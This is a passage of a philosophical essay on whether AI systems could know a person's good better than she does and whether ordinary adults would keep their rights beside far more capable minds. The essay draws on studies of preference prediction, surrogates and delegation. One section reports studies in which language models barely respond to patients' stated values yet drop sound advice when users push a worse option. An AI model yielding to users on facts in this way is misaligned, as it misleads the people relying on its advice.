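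Irish law does not give everyone the right to decide without a test of ability. In July 2026 the High Court judge Conor Dignam ruled that a mentally ill woman's advance directive was invalid. She had used it to refuse psychiatric treatment, even if refusing put her life at risk (The Irish Times, *Mentally ill woman's advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court*, 2026).

Support can make such conflicts rarer, as the French trial suggests, by helping people plan before a crisis and accept care they might otherwise have fought. It can't settle a conflict with someone who has had all the help she wants and still refuses. Of the people Tinland and colleagues offered a peer worker, 53 were still compulsorily admitted to hospital within the year. The trial can't show how many of them would have come to harm if left alone, because French doctors could compel admission throughout.

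## Can an AI know better than a person what is good for that person?

Mill thought that ordinary adults know their own feelings and circumstances better than officials working from general rules. But an AI system may have read a person's messages, medical records and bank statements, and may know far more about medicine and finance than that person does. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people already use standalone AI systems each month.

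Hannah sings in a choir and has a small, slow-growing thyroid cancer. A surgeon could remove it, with a slight risk of damaging her voice, or her doctors could watch it and operate only if it grows. Anyone who wants to say which is better for her has to make three judgments:

- *Means.* How likely is each option to keep her alive, and to keep her singing?
- *Wants.* How much extra risk of dying would she accept to protect her voice?
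- *Goals.* Should singing matter to her that much?

An adviser could be excellent at finding ways to achieve a goal but hopeless at understanding what a person wants, so evidence that an AI is better than people at the first does not show that it can do the second.

### Serving a goal someone already has

Mill's premise that people are the best judges of their own good was always weak about the means to that good. Hannah can't feel how fast her tumour is growing, so she relies on a doctor. Software can now give some of the same advice.

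*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how language models and physicians rank preventive services by priority. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.84 with one style of prompt. Models that reason through a problem before answering reached 0.92, against 0.77 for the others. The models agreed with physicians in 198 of the 210 comparisons where physicians were nearly unanimous. Agreement was consistently low where physicians were more divided, which is probably where a patient's own priorities matter most. A study like this can show that models match physicians' judgment but not that they exceed it, because it uses the physicians' ranking as the right answer.

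Good advice seems to improve people's choices if the adviser is on their side. Schleef (2026) first found out what participants preferred, then had them choose with the help of a recommendation algorithm. They picked options with a higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. Even an AI that knows a shopper perfectly can use that knowledge to benefit the shop instead.

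Advice about means also has to start from the right goal. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested language models on two cases based on hospital notes, along with statements of what the patient valued. Every response mentioned those values, but they shifted the recommendations by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressively to treat. The differences between models were larger. On the heart case, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 2. If Hannah had consulted them, her advice might have depended more on which company's model she asked than on anything she said about singing. However, the study used only two cases, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

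Models can also yield too easily to a user's preference. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), when users speaking as patients or caregivers said they preferred a worse option, models had switched their advice by the fifth turn more often than when users were neutral. The size of this increase did not clearly depend on whether the user was the patient or a caregiver.

Hannah's adviser should change its recommendation if she says she would rather die sooner than lose her voice, because she is saying what she wants. It should stand firm if she claims, falsely, that thyroid surgery never damages anyone's voice. Models that barely respond to users' values but readily accept their factual mistakes get this backwards. But these are faults in particular systems, which developers may well fix, and people have no general advantage in judging how to achieve their own aims.

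### Knowing what someone wants

Hannah can say for herself how much her voice matters to her. When a patient is unconscious, a relative usually has to decide, and in many countries the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Lawyers and doctors call this substituted judgment.

Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 older studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Researchers asked each patient which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked the surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.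 Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

Talking beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates more accurate. One small 1994 study, reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, linked earlier discussions to greater accuracy. But *I Wish I Knew* concludes from other research that such conversations may only make surrogates less likely to admit they don't know.

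Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, because many patients want the same things. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients could choose between a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke and no treatment. Their surrogates predicted 192 of the answers correctly, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time.

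A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement possible. Here chance agreement is about 95.1%, so kappa is (96 − 95.1) ÷ (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another scenario kappa was slightly below zero. On those questions, knowing the patient personally did almost nothing to raise agreement above chance.

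In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing some of this guesswork with statistics. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use characteristics such as age, education and religion to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Critics complained that this treats a patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version that uses a language model trained further on data about the individual patient. They are still working on a prototype.

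Another group built a simpler predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy reaching 70.6%. That figure is for a single yes-or-no question, and we can't tell from it how much better the models did than simply guessing the more common answer for everyone. Still, the result suggests that it isn't hard to predict this preference better than a partner can.

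Language models have also had some success at predicting attitudes outside medicine. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI agents to imitate 1,000 real people by giving a language model the transcript of an in-depth interview with each person. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains that they scored the agents against how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports that agents given the interviews reached 83% of that benchmark on a general social survey, compared with 86% for agents given both interviews and survey answers and 74% for agents given only demographic facts.

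Suppose Hannah repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks. An agent based on an interview with her, and 83% as accurate as she is at reproducing her answers, would match about 66% of them. An agent that knew only her demographic facts would match about 59%, so the interview would add about seven correct answers in a hundred. Much of the first agent's accuracy would come from knowledge of people like Hannah.

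*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires. Models meant to answer as a particular person often stayed close to the population average. Because most people are fairly near that average, the models could have a low average error without having learned much about anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only within limits.

All of these tests treat the person's own answers as correct, but an AI could still do better on them than the person, because people waver. If Hannah says "yes" seven times in ten when asked on different days whether she wants the operation, two of her answers will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A forecaster that always predicts "yes" will be right 70% of the time, which is 121% of Hannah's own consistency. Park's agents score well below 100% on this measure, but there is no reason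 to think that better agents must stay below it.

A forecaster with a score like that would know what Hannah usually says, but it might not know what she wants. Perhaps she thinks most clearly on the days when she has been to choir practice, remembers what she could lose, and says "no". The forecaster could tell her that she normally says "yes", and she might be glad to know, but she would still have to work out which of her moods to trust.

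The same uncertainty affects patients who can't speak. Developers of a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they first had to decide whether it should predict the instruction on the patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted there. Earp and colleagues add that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who dies. A patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before, since a serious illness can change what people care about. Researchers can compare predictors on hypothetical questions, as they did with surrogates, and hope that the results apply to real decisions.

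Even a perfect prediction would establish only what a patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this factual matter from the moral claim that others ought to act on it. The moral claim is easy to accept for the unconscious man whose wife remembers his views on machines, because a prediction is the closest anyone can get to his decision. It is harder to see why a prediction should replace Hannah's own answer, since she is awake.

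### Which goals someone should have

Studies of prediction cannot show whether Hannah ought to care so much about singing. If what is good for her depends on her own attitudes, the answer depends on what she would want after careful reflection, and an AI might one day predict that well. If some things are good for people whatever they think, an AI might understand those things better than she does. Researchers can check a forecast about a tumour against what happens to it, but they would have no agreed way to check whether the AI understood these things better, because philosophers still disagree about what a good life is.

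Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to help people flourish. They accept that flourishing varies between cultures and individuals, and argue that users and communities must keep deciding which goals a system pursues. If Hannah asked an AI to hold her to her long-term aims when she is tempted to skip practice, she would be receiving what they call "consented guidance", but if a company chose those aims for her, it would be "technocratic imposition". Someone could agree with them about who should choose Hannah's goals and still believe that the AI would choose better ones.

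A more ambitious argument is that some goals do not exist until a person chooses them. Ada is nineteen and equally drawn to teaching music and to marine biology. Whichever she chooses, she will come to care about it, and at fifty she will not be able to imagine another life. If the argument is right, an AI could not learn from any amount of data about Ada at nineteen that she is really a teacher, because that is not yet true.

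Regret is a problem for this argument. Suppose Ada chooses teaching, finds that a room full of noisy children exhausts her, and leaves after three years. She will probably say she made a mistake. That makes sense if teaching was already wrong for her when she chose it, and an adviser who knew how she reacts to noise might have warned her. Some regret does come from change, and a defender can reply that Ada may have changed, but noise bothered her just as much at nineteen.

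When people revise their preferences, it is often hard to tell whether they are discovering what they want or deciding it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them in case they became unable to. Over five rounds of scenarios, nine of them changed at least one stated preference. After the fourth scenario, one participant cut the settings for trade-offs involving pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". This person may have always thought so and needed a vivid case to bring it out, or may have decided on the spot. Either way, an AI that relied only on the first-round answers would have used the wrong settings.

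So the argument probably holds for some choices and fails for others. If an AI predicts a 90% chance that Ada will be content as a teacher and a 90% chance that she will be content as a biologist, its predictions give no reason to prefer either career. If the chances are 90% and 20%, the predictions give important information about her that she may not have. Hannah's case is different because she has loved singing for years, so she already has a goal to discover. Smokers who want to live to see their grandchildren also already have a goal.

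If the AI steers Ada towards teaching and she grows to love it, its forecast will have come true partly because of the steering. She might have been just as grateful for the other life, so her later approval would be poor evidence that the AI had known best.

Where the argument holds, it shows that the AI doesn't know in advance which life is right for Ada. But Ada doesn't know either, and the argument doesn't show that she has to be the one who chooses. Many people have joined the family bakery because their parents insisted, and have come to love baking. Deriving a right to decide from this argument requires the further claim that it matters who set the goal, which is close to what Kantians have long believed.

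### What people will pay to decide

People often value control over their decisions for its own sake. In *The Control Premium*, the economists Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tried to measure how much by letting participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates of who would be right would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can also lead people to bet on themselves, but an earlier version of the paper concluded that it could not explain the whole effect.

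Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz also found in 2014 that people valued the right to decide at more than it could earn them. But participants were deciding about a project that affected other people's earnings as well as their own, so they may have been paying partly for power over someone else.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp later designed a cleaner test in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They first gave each participant ten choices between lotteries, to find two that the participant valued equally. They then measured how much the participant would pay to pick between those two instead of letting another person pick. Since both lotteries were equally attractive, choosing could not get the participant a better one.

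Of 1,422 people, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. For a lottery worth £10 on average, those who preferred to choose would pay about £1.40 to do so, and those who preferred not to would pay about 90p to avoid it. The average across everyone was 50p in favour of choosing. This average was slightly higher among the people whose choices were most consistent, so careless answers don't explain it.

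People paid half as much on average when a coin toss, rather than another person, would decide for them. They seem to have been paying partly to stop somebody else from deciding. If so, they might object less to an AI delegate than to a human one.

Some evidence supports this. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), people could hand over hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. They handed over too few to either, even after learning that both would do better than them, but they were more willing to use the AI. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that acted for them, although the latter produced the largest gains. Participants had not been told how well the AI performed, so some may have kept control out of reasonable caution.

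Whether people give up control depends on which judgment they would be handing over. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment by economists in which most people let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised expected value. Noticeably fewer did so if it was designed to infer their preferences from their past choices. They seem to have trusted software more to do the arithmetic than to identify what they liked.

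People are also more willing to delegate a decision if they can take it back. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found that between 45% and 86% of participants handed over pricing decisions, and significantly more did so when they could override the algorithm. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations. Many were happy to let an AI do much of the work as long as they kept oversight or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

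An AI that cares about a person's good should count her preference for making her own choices as part of it. Suppose Hannah would give up 5% of her investment returns to pick her own funds. She is better off choosing if an AI's picks would earn her 3% more, but if they would earn her 20% more, the gain outweighs her wish to choose. In Groll's terms, the preference makes her will only substantially decisive, whereas a right to decide would settle the matter.

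The preference also varies too much between people to be the source of the right. More than a quarter of the people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment would have paid to avoid choosing, but nobody thinks that others may therefore run their lives without asking them. They can hand over a decision because it is theirs. Nor does strongly wanting control over something give a person the right to it. A father might pay a great deal to choose his adult son's career, but the choice would still belong to the son.

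## Would ordinary adults keep their rights beside far more capable minds?

On the threshold conception, Vera has no authority over Nina's savings because Nina is competent enough to manage them. But the ability she needs depends on how hard savings are to manage, and that can change. In his 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, Wikler argued that ordinary people could lose their rights if technology made only some people much more intelligent.

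### Why the enhanced might take charge

Wikler's argument, which Overcoming Bias quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

1. The majority arranges society to suit itself, which can make less able people incompetent without their having changed at all.
2. Societies already restrict such people's rights in order to protect them.
3. A large group of enhanced people could arrange a world that suited them but was too complicated for everyone else.
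4. They could then rightly restrict everyone else's rights, for the same reason.

Wikler concluded that cognitively enhanced people would be within their rights to restrict the liberty of ordinary adults. He had well-meaning people in mind, and he noted that humane governments try to leave those they restrict as much free choice as is safe. He also wondered whether ordinary people who object are being inconsistent, perhaps objecting only because they would be the ones restricted.

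The last step of Wikler's argument is questionable. Wikler is right that nobody now thinks the right to self-determination rules out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. A city may have income tax and bus timetables even though some residents find them baffling. But it doesn't follow that the majority may adopt any arrangement it likes. A planning authority can require a ramp at the town hall without requiring a lift in every house. To reach his conclusion, Wikler needs the stronger claim that enhanced people may build a world nobody else can manage, even if they could have built a manageable one with little sacrifice, and then take control of those who can't cope. That claim is hard to accept even in the case of Leo and his forty-page loan agreement.

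Conversely, someone who is sure that enhanced people would wrong her by taking over her affairs has a reason to wonder whether her own society wrongs Leo. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, asked paternalists whether they would accept rule by future people with greatly enhanced minds. A paternalist who says no has to explain why her judgment is good enough to overrule Leo's if the enhanced people's judgment is not good enough to overrule hers.

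An ordinary adult might say that she doesn't trust the more capable minds. In *Human Enhancement*, a blog review of the book that contains Wikler's chapter, Peter (2009) complains that the chapter is too complacent about motives. He thinks the biggest problem with paternalism so far is that paternalists think more about their own interests than about the people they control, and that enhancement would not naturally make them altruists. This is a good reason to fear such guardians, but it doesn't settle what honest ones would be entitled to do.

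### A liberal reply

In 2023 another philosopher, Michael Gentzel, defended ordinary people with the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". He accepts that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. He denies that it lets enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability, because they are still competent even if others are more so.

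This is enough to answer Vera, or an enhanced neighbour who merely judges better than Nina does. But Wikler's point was that Nina may no longer be competent in a world built for enhanced people. If competence means being able to handle the ordinary tasks of adult life, and those tasks become too hard for her, Gentzel's principle then allows others to restrict her, as it already allows them to restrict Leo.

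A liberal could try to tie competence to an ability that doesn't depend on a person's surroundings, such as the ability to tell options apart and answer for choosing one of them. This helps with many decisions. Nina will be able to answer for her choice of husband however clever her neighbours become. It helps less with decisions about her savings, because people can answer only for what they roughly understand, and she may not have even a rough understanding of what she would be signing.

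Alternatively, the liberal could accept that the competence threshold moves but deny that those who moved it may benefit from the change. Similarly, a landlord who removes the stairs can't evict the top-floor tenant because she can't reach her flat. This seems right where the enhanced made life harder in order to take control, or where they could easily have avoided making it harder. It is less convincing where the change does a great deal of good. If researchers replace two mediocre cancer drugs with thirty better ones, choosing a treatment becomes harder, but patients can hardly claim to have been wronged as the tenant was.

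Under Gentzel's reply, ordinary adults keep their right of self-determination even when others are more competent. Whether they would also keep it if the world became too difficult for them to manage depends on where the threshold of competence lies and who may move it.

### Putting AI in the place of the enhanced

AI systems could threaten Nina's right to manage her savings in three ways, which people can easily run together:

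- *Better judgment.* An AI decides better than Nina about her savings, though managing them is no harder than before.
- *A harder world.* AI systems make finance so complicated that Nina can't manage her savings unaided.
- *Higher status.* An AI has a higher moral status than Nina, so its interests or rights count for more than hers.

Each of these can happen without the others. A few thousand mediocre AI systems writing forty-page contracts would be enough to make the world harder for ordinary adults to manage. An AI could be an excellent judge of investments without having any moral status.

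AI also differs from Wikler's enhanced majority in a way that favours Nina. Jackson required JB to have only the broad understanding expected of the general population. If most people enhanced themselves, that expectation might rise, and Nina might no longer meet it. A clever AI is not part of the general population, so it doesn't raise the standard directly, and if it makes the world too hard for Nina, it probably makes it too hard for most of her neighbours. Nearly all theorists of competence would reject a test that most adults fail. They would therefore not call Nina incompetent, but she might still be unable to manage.

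An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the right is based on. Suppose a scale measures how well people can manage their own savings. Leo scores 35, Nina 60 and Vera 80, and adequate management requires 40. Then an AI arrives that would score 300. At first nothing else changes. Some years later, prices move every few seconds and sellers' software tailors each offer to the buyer's weaknesses, so adequate management now requires 70.

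We need more figures to apply the view that people should decide for themselves when it does them good. Suppose deciding for herself is worth £1,000 a year to Nina, including the practice and satisfaction it brings. Her mistakes cost her £600 a year in the simpler world and £5,000 a year in the harder one, compared with the AI's choices.

| Ground of the right | An AI arrives, but 40 is still enough | Managing savings now takes 70 |
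|---|---|---|
| Unconditional status | Nina decides | Nina decides, and loses more money |
| Status above a threshold | Nina decides | Nina loses the right, if the threshold follows the difficulty of the task |
| Good results | Nina decides, and is £400 better off | The AI decides, because deciding would leave Nina £4,000 worse off |
| Better judgment | The AI decides | The AI decides |

Under the threshold view, the AI's score of 300 makes no difference in either column. Vera, at 80, keeps her right throughout, although the AI outscores her by almost as much as it outscores Nina. Nina loses her right because she scores ten points below the new threshold. Under the comparative view, the AI would have needed a score of only 61 to take over from Nina.

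### How far ahead is too far?

Someone could object to the threshold view that Vera's lead over Nina may be too small to matter, and that an AI's lead would matter because it is enormous.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) draws a distinction between thresholds that is also useful here. No improvement beyond a *strong* threshold ever makes a difference, whereas beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts its students. Someone who barely qualified for the intermediate Spanish class and someone who nearly qualified for the advanced one are taught together, but a student who is far better than both joins a higher class.

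Agar observes that the equality of all human persons is consistent with either kind. If "moderate" covers the whole range of human ability above the minimum, then everyone alive is in the intermediate class, and nobody has yet met anyone from a higher one. Our long habit of ignoring differences between people like Nina and Vera is therefore poor evidence about how to treat a difference ten times as large.

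Whether a competence threshold is strong enough to protect ordinary adults from being overruled by far more capable minds depends on what it is for. A school that teaches students at their own level has reason to put them in different classes when the gap between them is big enough. A driving test checks that a woman is safe to drive her own car, and a racing driver's greater skill doesn't entitle him to take the wheel from her. If competence is only an entry condition for a right that people have on other grounds, it works like the driving test, and an AI's lead gives it no claim to overrule them, however large. But if the threshold is only a rough way to pick out people whom it isn't worth overruling, it is weak. Resentment and the risk of abuse can make it not worth letting one ordinary adult overrule another, but it could still be worth letting a much better judge do so.

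People who defend equal rights by pointing to a threshold therefore have to say which kind of threshold they mean, which Wikler's puzzle about ordinary and gifted people did not require.

### Losing the right one decision at a time

Competence is the ability to make a particular decision, so a harder world would not make Nina incompetent at everything. She could lose control of her pension and still decide where she lives, whom she marries and whether she has an operation.

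Some of those decisions may get harder too. Hannah, the singer with thyroid cancer, had two options, and her doctors could explain them in an afternoon. If AI systems designed forty treatments, each with its own odds, she might be unable to compare them. But she could still say that she would rather run some risk of dying than lose her voice, and she could still refuse all forty. She would lose the ability to choose among means well before she lost the ability to choose among goals. She would therefore keep a good deal of control, but less than it seems, because whoever picks the means also decides how to make the trade-offs she never thought to mention.

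The demands on people may already be rising. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* to be protected from neurotechnology, a 2021 article, says that advanced societies seem to need more and more cognitive ability to manage complex processes, and that populations in many countries are ageing, which tends to slow thinking and weaken some kinds of memory. If both trends continue, more people will fall short of the threshold even if no AI tries to take anything from them. The article suggests widespread neurological enhancement as a possible response. Changing people's brains is drastic, and there are easier ways to help them with tasks such as paperwork.

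### Help that lifts people up

AI can make the world easier to manage as well as harder. Suppose an AI assistant adds 25 points to what anybody can handle, raising Leo from 35 to 60 and Nina from 60 to 85. While managing savings requires only 40, Leo passes for the first time in his life and gains a right he never had, even though the same technology threatens Nina's right. Once the requirement rises to 70, Nina passes with the assistant's help, but Leo fails again.

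Whether Nina is the one passing depends on what the assistant does. It might summarize a pension contract in a page, show her what she would live on at seventy under each option, and answer all her questions. She then understands the choice and can take responsibility for it, much as people do with the human help that supported decision-making provides. Or it might recommend option C and wait for her to press "accept". In that case she has decided to trust the assistant but hasn't made a decision about pensions herself. People often make decisions of that kind, for instance when they hire an accountant, and Nina may be competent to make this one.

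People already hold rights that depend on a device, though a critic might say that such a right is not much of a right. A driver who fails the eyesight test without her glasses may drive with them on, and nobody doubts that she is the one driving. But Nina's assistant differs from glasses because a company could adjust it remotely so that she mostly notices the businesses it favours. If she can manage her savings only while the assistant works properly, whoever controls it can end her competence, and with it her right. Her position then starts to look like Feinberg's home rule.

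Nina might also turn the assistant down. Bognar (2025) considers a similar problem in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*. He imagines a decent liberal state where safe genetic enhancements are affordable and open to all. Many people still refuse them because they distrust the government, the companies or the science, as many distrusted the Covid vaccines. Over generations, their descendants fall far behind in health, intelligence and income.

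Bognar sees no reason why both groups could not have the same civil liberties and votes, since many countries already have large differences in health without such differences in rights. He also thinks that officials must not treat the refusers as incompetent. Ignoring evidence is irrational, but it is something people do for themselves, and a state that counted it as incompetence would soon be forcing medical treatment on them. Likewise, refusing an assistant because she distrusts the company that makes it does not show that Nina can't decide, and might even show that she can.

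Equal rights on paper may not be enough. Bognar considers the worry that the abler group would turn its advantages into lasting power, and that exploitation and domination would follow. He doubts that a liberal state has a clean way out. If it bans the enhancements, it takes the side of people who think them wicked, and if it leaves everyone free to choose, it may slide towards a society of masters and underlings. (He adds in a footnote that the unenhanced could end up on top instead, if politicians managed to exploit their distrust.)

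### Who owes people a manageable world?

A company that digs up a pavement should build a walkway round the hole. It would be absurd for the company to leave the hole open and then ask a court for authority over the pedestrians who fall in. Likewise, those who make finance too hard for Nina should first try to keep it manageable for her, and should have a much better reason than convenience before anyone takes control of her savings.

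AI may put Nina at a disadvantage without any one person or company having caused it. Thousands of banks, shops and customers could each adopt useful software for sensible reasons, and together create a market that Nina can't use without an assistant. Philosophers call this structural injustice. Bognar describes it as a situation in which everyone follows the accepted rules and pursues their own goals, but the combined effect puts some group under a systematic threat of disadvantage that nobody intended. He is unsure whether the idea supports the people in his example, since they chose to go without something that the state would have given them. Nina's complaint is stronger because she didn't choose the changes that made an assistant necessary, even if she chose to go without one.

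If no single person is responsible, the duty falls most naturally on governments, which can set rules for everyone. A government might require every bank to offer a plain savings account with one rate and no surprises. This would cost other customers little, and Vera and her software could still seek better returns elsewhere. Wikler is right that the less talented can't veto every arrangement, but this does little to support his conclusion, because keeping one simple option available burdens others far less than keeping everything simple.

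More capable people may also gain from helping others. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, treat schooling as a long-established form of enhancement and point out that educating one worker tends to make that worker's colleagues more productive. Someone who can manage her own affairs is probably a better neighbour, customer and colleague than someone who can't.

None of this guarantees that Nina keeps her right. If a government has tried plain accounts, honest assistants and patient explanations, and some decision is still beyond her, a defender of the threshold view has to let someone else make it, as people now do for Leo. The duty requires the government to try helping her first. And if ordinary adults would be owed this help in a world built for AI, it is hard to see why Leo isn't owed it already.

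### Is there a status above persons?

The remaining threat to Nina's rights is that she may have a lower status than these minds, however competent she is. People generally think that a person matters more than a dog, and that a firefighter who can carry only one of them out of a burning house should therefore carry the person. Perhaps a sufficiently advanced mind would matter more than Nina in the same way.

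Allen Buchanan, who with Brock defended the standard of competence that rises with risk, argued in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) against the idea that far more capable minds would have a higher moral status than ordinary adults. He considers accounts that define a person as a being that can reason about what to do, or that can hold others accountable and answer to them in turn. On these accounts, giving a sheep the mind of a human adult would raise its status. But once a being has these abilities, improving them doesn't raise its status further. Improving a person's reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status.

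Buchanan conceded that people's failure to imagine a higher status does not prove it impossible, but he found the idea unconvincing without an account of what the higher threshold would be. According to *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), a reply to Buchanan and other commentators, he was still doubtful three years later.

Jeff McMahan is more open to the idea. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He starts from the thought that people are not strictly inviolable. Most people think it could be right to kill one innocent person if only that would save enough others from murder. Suppose everyone agreed that about a thousand is enough. McMahan finds it fairly plausible that it could then be right to kill one ordinary person to save only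 900 supra-persons, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

Part of this may have nothing to do with status. McMahan also supposes that supra-persons would live much longer and be capable of far greater well-being, so each would lose more by dying. Someone might save a child before a ninety-year-old for a similar reason, without thinking the child has a higher status.

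McMahan's better argument is about consistency. Most people believe that human beings with the most severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as everyone else. If supra-persons also had the same status as ordinary people, they would rank no higher than people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, even though the mental gap between those two groups would be more than twice as wide as the gap between ordinary people and the cleverest animals. That would make sense if status did not depend on mental capacities, but then it is hard to explain why animals rank lower than people. McMahan thinks the belief that there is only one threshold, with all of humanity safely above it, is "too congenial to be true".

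Even so, he suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities would not be enough. Supra-persons would need a new capacity, as different from ours as self-consciousness is from anything a sheep has. He speculates that it could be a kind of free will that people believe they have but may lack, or the power to feel another individual's experiences directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, though he admits that this proves nothing.

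Agar thinks there is a reason nobody can properly describe the new capacity. If higher status depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who truly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. Beings who fall short might notice only the effects, such as others repeatedly redirecting suffering towards them for reasons they can't follow. He therefore proposes that people defer to sincere minds that don't share their limits, as a student defers to better mathematicians. Agar says he still finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because people who understand mathematics better than he does believe it.

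The comparison makes the deferrer's position look stronger than it is. Mathematicians gain nothing if a student accepts that 0.999… equals 1, and the student can follow a good part of the proof. A mind that told people it outranked them would have a large stake in whether they believed it and, on Agar's own account, could not show them why it was true. People would also have to know that the mind was sincere. McMahan's suspicion of beliefs that suit the people who hold them applies to this mind as much as to us.

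Agar's practical advice does not depend on any of this. He thinks it would be wrong to risk creating beings of higher status, because their needs would take precedence over ours. Nobody has a duty to create such beings, and people can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

### Could an AI be a person?

An AI would presumably have to be at least a person before it could outrank persons. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could be a person without being sentient, which usually means having experiences that feel good or bad. They use Rawls's account, on which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, and that most philosophers who discuss the moral status of AI are therefore wrong to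 focus on whether it could be sentient.

They do not think today's AI systems are persons, or that later ones will become persons by accident. Somebody would have to design an AI to have both capacities in a stable, lasting form. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably have feelings, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. They think an artificial person would need only roughly ordinary human ability, not genius.

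An objector may feel that this misses the question that matters, whether an AI can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that nobody thinks people deserve respect only because they can feel pain. People also reason, keep agreements and pursue a life they think worth living, and these are the features an advanced AI is most likely to share.

They see four possible responses to their conclusion. People could add sentience to Rawls's requirements, abandon his account, give artificial persons the same rights as human beings, or accept them as persons but rethink what persons of such different kinds owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because artificial persons would differ from human ones in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they cooperate.

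This kind of personhood poses little threat to Nina's authority over her own life. Rawls treated both capacities as a range property, so an AI with far more of them would still have the same status as any other person. It would have a claim to run its own life, whatever that involved, but not hers. A system with no sense of justice would not be a person on this view, even if it outscored her by 300 to 60.

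### Would higher status bring authority?

Even if Agar is right and an AI has a higher status than any human being, it isn't obvious that the AI would have any authority over Nina's savings.

On McMahan's account, status mainly determines how much it takes to justify sacrificing someone. Higher status therefore gives someone a kind of priority over others, but not authority over them. Other drivers have to let an ambulance through, but its crew can't tell them where to go. Killing a supra-person in a coma would be as hard to justify as killing any other supra-person, yet the one in the coma would have authority over nobody. Authority can also exist without any difference in status, since parents decide about their daughter's operation though she matters as much as they do.

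The way people treat animals need not mean that ordinary adults would lose their rights beside far more capable minds. People often defend their rule over sheep by saying that people matter more, but different parts of that rule need different justifications. A farmer who keeps a sheep off the motorway can appeal to the fact that it doesn't understand traffic, while one who sends it to slaughter can appeal only to its lower status. The first justification doesn't apply to Nina, who understands traffic. The second wouldn't allow her to be treated like the sheep, because McMahan's higher threshold would leave the existing one where it is. She would still be far above any animal, and only something close to a catastrophe could justify sacrificing her.

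A defender of AI rule could say that the higher status includes a right to command, for reasons that humans can't grasp. Even if it does, Nina would have no more reason to obey than a sheep has. Darwall's sergeant can expect the private to obey because the private can recognise the sergeant's authority and hold him to its limits. People couldn't hold an authority to its limits if none of them could understand it.

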